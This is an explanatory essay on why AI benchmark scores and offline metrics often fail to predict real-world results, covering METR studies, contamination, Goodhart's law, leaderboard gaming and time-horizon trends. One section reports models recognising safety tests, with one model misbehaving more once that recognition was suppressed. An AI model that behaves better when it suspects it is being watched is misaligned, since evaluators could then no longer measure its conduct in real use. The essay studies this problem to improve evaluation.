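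Pinterest uses a series of models to retrieve candidate ads, shorten the list, and rank what is left more carefully, before an auction decides which ads to show. One of the models that shorten the list predicts how likely an ad is to lead to a purchase or a similar action. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Online-offline discrepancy*, new versions of this model reduced prediction error on logged data by 20–45%, but in live tests the advertisers' cost per action stayed the same or rose slightly in key segments.

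In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), Cheng, Wang and colleagues, engineers at Pinterest, described how they investigated why a new ad model's better offline results did not carry over to live use. They first ruled out simpler explanations. The new model really was better on the offline data, it did not time out more often, and raising its share of traffic from about 20% to about 70% did not help. They then found that the offline test had in effect measured a different model from the one Pinterest was running. The model had learned to depend on several kinds of information about the ads that were in the training logs but never reached it in live use. The live system also compared representations of users' requests and of ads that sometimes came from different versions of the model.

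Repairing these faults brought the live model closer to the tested one, but better predictions still did not always lower costs, because the second stage can only pass on ads that the first retrieved, and later stages may undo its choices. Beyond a certain point, improving this one model no longer improved the results.

The travel site Booking.com similarly found no correlation between offline gains for many models and changes in business metrics in randomised trials. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reproduces the developers' chart of this comparison. The developers called offline performance "just a health check". Some models may already have achieved most of the available gain, and others may have learned to attract clicks that did not lead to bookings. Customers also seemed to dislike some predictions for being too accurate. In a separate experiment,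 artificially slowing the site significantly reduced bookings, so a more accurate model can lose money if it takes longer to run.

Offline tests can also lead developers to reject methods that users would have liked. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) compared recommendations based on the words in users' documents with ones based on citations. The word-based method scored five to fifteen times better offline, depending on the metric, but only slightly better with real users. A third method, which relied on a stereotype of the typical user, did so badly offline that nobody would have tested it further, yet users rated its recommendations reasonably well. A company that tests only the methods that score best offline on users would never discover such mistakes.

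### A chain of separate claims

Someone who expects a model to do well at work because it did well on a benchmark assumes that it will do as well on new questions of the same kind, that it will do as well on the real task, that the finished product will behave like the bare model, and that the people checking its output will catch most of the remaining errors. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that even when separate studies support each of these assumptions, the overall conclusion may still lack support.

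Reynolds calls an inference from observed to unobserved cases a projection, and uses "projectibility" to mean whether the evidence warrants that inference. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any set of observations fits many incompatible generalisations. For example, a high score on legal questions that come with all the necessary documents fits two hypotheses equally well: that the model is good at legal reasoning, and that it is good at answering questions about documents it has been given. These hypotheses lead to different predictions only when a lawyer asks the model to find the documents, so more questions of the original kind can't show which is correct.

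To check whether the inferences from two studies can be connected, Reynolds describes the start and end of each inference by five features: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If the features at the end of the first inference don't match those at the start of the second, the evaluator needs further evidence to connect them. At Pinterest, for example, the object tested changed between the offline test and the live one.

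Reynolds gives a hypothetical example from law. In one study, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Both figures could be accurate while a fifth of the final memos omit a court decision that settles the question, because neither study looked for omissions. In a similar case with real products, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on authoritative databases. Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds cites, found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

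A chain can also fail when the studies do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the memo still has one after review. Then:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), summed over the possible values of D

One study may establish how defects in drafts depend on the benchmark score, P(D | B), and another how often defects survive review, P(Z | D). But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review given the benchmark score of the system that produced it. P(Z | D) can be used instead only if reviewers are equally good at catching defects from strong and weak systems.

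Suppose two systems each write 1,000 drafts. The weaker system's errors are mostly invented citations, which are easy to catch, while the stronger system's are mostly omissions of relevant cases, which are harder to catch.

| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 300 | 100 |
| Expected to survive if reviewers catch 90% | 30 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers actually catch | 99% | 63% |
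| Defects that actually survive | 3 | 37 |

Anyone who combined the two findings would choose the wrong system, even though both findings are correct. Reviewers do catch 90% of the defects (360 of 400), and the system with the higher score does write fewer defective drafts.

A law firm can avoid this problem by measuring final memos directly, as in another of Reynolds's invented cases. The firm wants to be confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect. In 200 requests about ending employment contracts, one final memo is defective, and the 95% upper bound is 2.35%, which supports using the product for those requests. In 200 requests about notice periods, 18 final memos are defective, so the product fails, although both kinds of request belong to employment law. The firm can reach these conclusions without the benchmark, but it still doesn't know whether the benchmark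 predicts defects, because it tested only one product.

Michael Kane's account of validity treats the interpretation and use of a score as a series of inferences that each need support. Reynolds acknowledges that this account can already accommodate this principle, and mainly contributes a procedure for finding gaps in a chain of evidence. The procedure can't determine how often such chains break in practice, which takes experiments.

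### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change (add it to the project). In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

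They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, approval was 35 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the automated tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. With only 47 human-written changes, their true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But even at 55%, the gap would be more than 15 points.

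Some of the rejected changes only broke the project's conventions, but others damaged other parts of the program or did not properly solve the problem, so the tests had missed real faults as well as poor style. Models with similar test scores also differed in code quality. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 problems respectively, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

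Automated tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found it in one.

The study tested the models under harder conditions than ordinary work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different for current models. Adjusted approval also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank when METR included only models that were the best when released.

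### Developers' time

Even code that a maintainer would merge may not save anyone time, because people have to give the model instructions and check its work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks in advance, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The effect is:

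S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%. Experts in economics and machine learning expected reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the experiment, the developers still believed that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%. Their misjudgment also weakens the evidence that Copilot's acceptance rate measures productivity, since researchers had validated that metric against programmers' own impressions.

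An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found a 56% speed-up, but the task was to write a very simple web server that had to pass tests the programmers could see. The projects in the METR trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. Both results can be correct because they apply to different tasks and people.

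The slowdown may not have lasted. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

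These omissions probably made AI look less useful than it was. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) calculated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to keep back. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it can't make those tasks representative of their work. Even an expensive metric can therefore become a less accurate measure of its construct, and this one did because the tools had become more popular.

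### Progress on realistic work

Test scores and results in use can both improve rapidly while a gap remains between them. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The index is much closer to paid work than most benchmarks, but it tests only finished products, so it doesn't measure how much time a client would spend on instructions and corrections.

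Merged code gives some evidence of improvement in real work. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes that about 500 accounts had contributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours of work. The estimates have the weaknesses of LLM judges, and people who build an AI coding tool are probably unusually good at using one. But the project had accepted all of the changes, so they had met standards beyond passing the tests.

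### When a cheap metric can predict an expensive one

Offline metrics are sometimes good predictors of online performance. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested eleven recommender systems in six simulated environments and found that offline and online results were correlated. But further offline gains brought smaller and smaller online gains, and the ranking of the systems depended on how much data they started with.

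Live logs can sometimes replace part of an experiment. If a new system would show an ad with a probability of 0.2, and the old one showed it with a probability of 0.1, an analyst can count each logged click on that ad twice:

estimated result = average of (logged outcome × P_new(action) / P_old(action))

The estimate becomes unstable when the old system rarely showed an ad, because a single click then gets a very large weight. Limiting the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) proposed a method that models this bias and compared several estimators with the results of real A/B tests. Developers can't use this kind of estimate to evaluate ads that the old system never showed.

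The most direct check is to compare many pairs of systems on both test scores and results in use. *How well do offline metrics predict online performance of product ranking models* did this for 114 pairs of systems that rank products in a shop's search results. The researchers mixed each pair's results in one list, recorded what customers bought over billions of queries, and used the purchases to test whether offline metrics had picked the better system.

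The number of pairs matters more than the number of queries. Suppose an offline metric correctly predicts the winner in 70% of pairs. If the pairs are independent, 114 of them give a 95% interval of about 62% to 78%. Ten pairs would give an interval of about 35% to 93%, so the metric might be no better than chance.

The correlation between offline and online scores also weakens because companies usually run live tests only on models that did well offline. If the scores follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.8 across all candidates, they will correlate at only about 0.48 among the top tenth by offline score. Booking.com's chart may partly reflect this selection, since it compared new models with ones that had already succeeded. An offline metric could therefore be good at eliminating bad models and still be of little use for choosing between good ones. Occasionally running a live test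 on a model that did poorly offline, provided it is safe, would help a company find out whether its metric can identify bad models.

For language models, the same check requires several models, each with a benchmark score and a result on the same real tasks. Testing one model on hundreds of requests doesn't help, because its benchmark score is the same for every request. The check is still needed when scores are reliable. In a study by Jung and colleagues, cited by Reynolds, questionnaires designed for humans gave moderately stable scores for language models, but the scores for sexism and racism ranked the models in roughly the opposite order to their behaviour on related tasks. METR compared test scores with maintainers' decisions for five models, which was enough to find a large gap but far too few to estimate how well the scores predict the decisions.

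## How a metric's meaning changes over time and under pressure

A company that has checked a benchmark against real-world results can't rely on that check forever. Models approach the top of the scale, the conditions of use change, test questions leak into training data, and developers begin to optimise for the score. Diaz and Madaio call this nonstationarity. Its causes should be distinguished because they need different remedies.

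### Near the ceiling

Most benchmarks have some errors in their answer keys. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key do little harm while models are weak. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions has the wrong answer listed for 50 of them, two models that really answer 60% and 50% of questions correctly will score about 57% and 47.5%, so the better one still wins. But the same 50 errors can reverse the order of two strong models.

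| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to the 950 questions with a correct key | 940 | 930 |
| Correct answers to the 50 questions with a wrong key | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong answers that match a wrong key | 0 | 15 |
| Real mistakes | 10 | 35 |
| Score | 94.0% | 94.5% |

Model B makes more than three times as many mistakes but ranks first. It could match the incorrect answer keys because it misreads questions as the annotators did, or because it was exposed to the answer key.

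Errors in the answer key also make progress harder to see. A model that improves from 98% to 99% real accuracy has halved its mistakes, but its score rises only from 93.1% to about 94.1%, so its apparent error rate falls by about a seventh. A perfect model would score 95%. A score of 97% would be a bad sign, because the model must have given at least 20 of the wrong answers in the key. Adding questions of the same quality would not help, since 5% of the new answers in the key would be wrong too. Someone has to correct the key or write a harder test.

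### When the surroundings change

Media platforms use consumption time to estimate how relevant an item is to a user. Diaz and Madaio point out that a change in surroundings, such as faster connections and devices, can change how consumption time relates to relevance.

Suppose a platform measures consumption time from the click, so the total includes loading time. On a slow connection, a page full of images takes 20 seconds to load and readers spend another 20 on it, while a plain article loads in 2 seconds and readers spend 30 on it. The platform records 40 seconds for the page and 32 for the article. After an upgrade, the page loads in 2 seconds and the article almost instantly, so the totals become 22 and 30. The article now ranks above the page, although readers are exactly as interested in each as before. Average consumption time has also fallen by more than a quarter, which a manager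 could easily mistake for a loss of interest.

An A/B test would prevent that mistake, but the metric would still favour slow pages. To fix this, the platform would have to compare viewing times with other evidence of interest, such as readers' own ratings, and repeat the comparison after each large change in technology. Diaz and Madaio add that disasters, new regulations and people learning to use the system differently can all change what behaviour means.

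### Leaked questions

A benchmark question tests reasoning only if the model hasn't already seen the answer. When test questions get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model can recall answers it could not have worked out. If a model that would get 60% of unseen questions right has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test, it will score 64% and beat an uncontaminated model that scores 63%.

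The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned more than a thousand problems to match GSM8K, the maths benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. Contamination therefore affected comparisons between models as well as the general level of scores. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

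Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so they have to consider who had access to the test questions. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Access is not evidence of training, and a set of problems that the developer has never seen can test whether it gained an advantage, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". A developer can also gain much of the same advantage without any leak by training on examples that closely resemble the test. Many suspect that developers have done this for SWE-bench.

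### Recognised tests

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, even when every question is new. This matters most for safety tests, which measure how a model chooses to behave as well as what it can do. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

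Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 5% of all others. If it classifies 80% of test cases as tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of 1.8%. If it classifies only 10% of real cases as tests, the rate in use will be 4.6%. A new version that correctly classifies 95% of test cases would lower the measured rate to 1.2%, an apparent improvement of a third, even if the 1% and 5% rates stayed the same.

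A model may mention that it could be in a test without this changing its behaviour. Evaluators can check whether the behaviour changes by making the test more realistic, or by suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and running the test again. When Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so at least part of that model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that they were tests.

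### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a problem in British monetary policy. Economists had found a fairly stable statistical relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and the Bank hoped to use it to control the money supply, but the relation then stopped holding. Goodhart concluded that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

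Later in the 1970s, Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Diaz and Madaio treat Campbell's law and Goodhart's as one, but only Campbell's includes the distortion of the activity itself. When schools judge teachers by test scores, some teachers coach pupils for the test, and a few have altered the results. The scores then become a worse measure of learning, as Goodhart would predict. If teachers also drop whatever the test leaves out, pupils learn less of it, and use of the metric has harmed their education.

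Goodhart's law can operate without anyone cheating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed this with language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model to score well on it. Measuring true human preference at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements to serve as proxies.

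The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moved the choice of answers from the model's original behaviour:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The improvement in the gold score then closely followed the curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it gives these results:

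| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Improvement in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

Meanwhile the proxy's score keeps rising, because the best of 10,000 answers scores higher on average than the best of 100. A developer who saw only the proxy would think the model was still getting better. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was R = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimisation before the decline. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

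The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment could not detect flaws that the gold standard shared with the proxies. To prevent the decline, Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used several proxies and gave each answer the lowest score that any of them assigned. This almost eliminated the decline for best-of-n. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that proxies often make the same mistakes, which an ensemble can't correct. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that do without a separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. Developers can still protect themselves by keeping at least one good measure that they never optimise.

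### How people respond to rankings

No person in Gao's experiment knew about the metric or had a reason to influence it. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined a case where people did, the response of American law schools to the annual rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. They use "reactivity" to mean the way people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it.

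Some schools improved their figures without becoming better schools. The magazine counted the admission-test scores of full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with low scores to part-time programmes. Others gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate. But the rankings also changed the schools themselves. Many moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. An evaluator could correct the test-score figures by including part-time students, but no change in the counting rules would restore the scholarships that poorer applicants lost.

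The rankings also helped produce the reputations they measured. The magazine asked academics and lawyers to rate schools, but few could know much about most of the nearly 200 on the list, so earlier rankings influenced their answers. A school that dropped a few places by chance could then lose applicants and reputation, which would lower its next ranking. A mistaken ranking can become accurate in this way, which makes the original error hard to detect later.

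People respond to the same metric in different ways. In *Metrics at Work*, Angèle Christin (2020) compared an American and a French newsroom that had similar web traffic data. In the New York newsroom, editors followed the figures closely, but staff writers largely ignored them and considered traffic the editors' concern. In the Paris newsroom, journalists criticised the figures but still checked them, partly because they saw traffic as a sign of their standing with the public. Diaz and Madaio conclude that a metric's effects depend on an organisation's norms and culture. With only two newsrooms, the study can't isolate which difference mattered most, but it is evidence against the idea that a metric has the same effect everywhere. If one AI company reorganises its work around a benchmark and another ignores it, the same score will mean different things for their models.

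### Leaderboards and the choice of what to submit

AI leaderboards create incentives like those of the law-school rankings. Branford and Kraft list praise, downloads, citations and public trust among the rewards for first place. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some large developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

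Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. On the Arena's scale, a model rated 20 points above its opponent is expected to win about 53% of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to show how much chance matters. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

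The platform, by then called LMArena, replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to all developers, and that such testing helps them learn which version people prefer. It objected that the study's simulation treated real differences between models as luck. It also pointed out that a released model keeps collecting new votes, which gradually remove any lucky advantage.

The reply is convincing about luck, as long as enough new votes arrive and the old ones don't dominate the score. But if the 27 versions really differ, developers will still be selecting the one that best attracts votes from Arena visitors, which isn't necessarily the one that other users need. For example, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the version Meta later released to the public came 32nd. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun,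 Meta's former chief AI scientist, as admitting that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together received about 30%. When they trained a model with more Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an LLM judge, rather than human voters, had scored that benchmark. The size of the gain on the Arena itself is therefore uncertain, though training on its visitors' questions very likely gives some advantage. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena's leaderboard.

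### Rankings that survive reuse

Developers can overfit a test even if its questions stay secret, because every score gives them some information about the correct answers. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and returns a score for each submission. Someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers, inverts every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote for each question. The combined answers will score about 60%, although random guessing would still score about 50% on new questions.

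Ordinary developers don't seem to overfit much to reused test sets by accident. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The old scores were therefore still useful for choosing a model, though they overstated how accurate it would be on the new images. Later work traced much of the ImageNet drop to differences in how the two sets of images were selected. A study of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, also found little serious overfitting.

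*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) discusses one explanation for this, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015. If developers react only when a model clearly beats the previous best, most submissions don't influence later ones. The number of questions a test needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If developers use every submission's score, the number of questions needed can grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

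The protection weakens when a leaderboard has several criteria, because many more models can be the best in some respect. Allouah and Duchi proved that, in the worst case, the required test size again grows with √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k. They also attacked four real multi-task benchmarks. Their programs first sent each question to one of two language models at random, then combined the random choices that had done well. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In another, it revealed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks.

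| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |

A false winner is an attacker that ranks first on the reused questions but not on questions held back from the test. The attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, far more than a normal developer would make. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. But the reassuring studies of image benchmarks mostly concern a single score, so they are weaker evidence about current language model leaderboards.

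### Measuring a trend with a changing test

Replacing old questions deals with saturation and contamination, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare. METR, which ran the trials with software developers, has had to face this with its time horizons. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it estimated how long skilled people would need for each of 170 tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. METR's formula is a form of item response theory, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty:

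P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

The horizon estimate is precise only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model can't do, and by early 2026 there were few left for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though it had more successes. The few real failures on easy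 tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

Horizon estimates also depended on a handful of hard tasks. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. The drop looks like contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from the suite's research-engineering tasks, and the model is also unusually good at similar problems elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot* had pointed out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training for those contests.

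METR has changed the suite in stages. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. It raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, although METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new suite also changed the trend.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
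|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had kept the old estimates for the earliest models, so the old and new trends were not independent.

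*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A trend across the old and new tasks is reliable only to the extent that results on the two sets are comparable.

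Educational testers learned to be careful with such changes in the 1980s. When America's national assessment of pupils showed an implausible drop in reading scores in 1986, investigators traced much of it to changes in the test booklets and timing. Albert Beaton, who helped lead the investigation, concluded: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." METR can't follow this advice literally, because it would soon learn nothing about new models from an unchanged suite. But it can keep some tasks in the new suite and run some models on both suites, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

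Overlapping models are not always available or informative. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. An old model that fails every long task also doesn't show how those tasks compare with one another, so METR needs models and tasks in the middle of the range to connect the two ends. Software can also affect the results. METR switched evaluation programs at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new program, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. These changes were well within the intervals, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old program.

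Human time gives all the suites a common unit, which most benchmarks lack. It works best if the estimated times are off by a similar factor throughout the range. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is correct. If only the long tasks are overestimated by a factor of two, a measured rise from 1 hour to 16 hours is really a rise from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings instead of four. If that rise took 16 months, the doubling time would be 5.3 months instead of 4.

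An independent reanalysis found the expected pattern. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

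Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling in the flat part of the curve represents less progress than a doubling later on.

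Longer tasks also change what METR is measuring. Newsroom America describes additions to the November work that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A trend measured on tasks that software can check may therefore not apply to research as a whole. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the original kind of time horizon may eventually not be worth maintaining, because most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained. Many possible replacements would not use human hours, so METR would have to run them alongside time horizons on the same models before it could continue the old trend.

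## Whether a test measures the same thing in different populations

METR has to keep its scale comparable while its tasks change. Evaluators who compare populations have a similar problem, because the same test can work differently across groups of people or languages. A gap between two groups' scores may therefore come from the test rather than the AI system.

### What a gap between groups can mean

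Suppose a company tests a filter that removes offensive posts. Annotators label a sample, and the metric is the share of posts on which the filter agrees with them. The filter scores 90% on posts from one community and 74% on posts from another. Reporting the two scores separately instead of averaging them is called disaggregated evaluation.

The obvious explanation is that the filter works less well for the other community. If the filter learned mostly from the first community's posts, it may miss insults in the other community's slang and remove harmless jokes. In that case, the scores are accurate and the company should improve the filter.

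The metric could also be biased. Suppose the annotators come from outside the second community and mislabel a fifth of its posts because they mistake friendly teasing for abuse. If the filter judged 90% of the second community's posts correctly, as in the first community, and its mistakes were unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, it would agree with the labels only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The company should then replace the labels.

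Or the communities may have conflicting standards. Members of both understand a joke about religion perfectly well, but most people in one community find it acceptable and most people in the other find it offensive. No label for the joke is right for both, so the score measures agreement with whoever supplied the labels. Offensiveness is then not a single construct, and more careful annotators would not make it one. (The conflict between fairness metrics in the COMPAS case is a separate problem, because it arises even if everyone accepts the labels.)

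Disaggregated evaluation would show the same 16-point gap in each case. It is designed to detect unequal service, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether a gap has another cause. It can also miss unequal service. If the filter had learned from the same annotators and copied all their mistakes, it would score 100% in the second community while misjudging a fifth of its posts.

### Measurement invariance

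The psychologist William Meredith published the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, apply it to language models:

F(X | trait, group) = F(X | trait)

X is the score and F is its probability distribution. The equation means that people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. The groups may still differ in the trait itself. A spelling test can be invariant even if one school's pupils get lower marks, provided that equally good spellers at both schools have the same chance of each mark.

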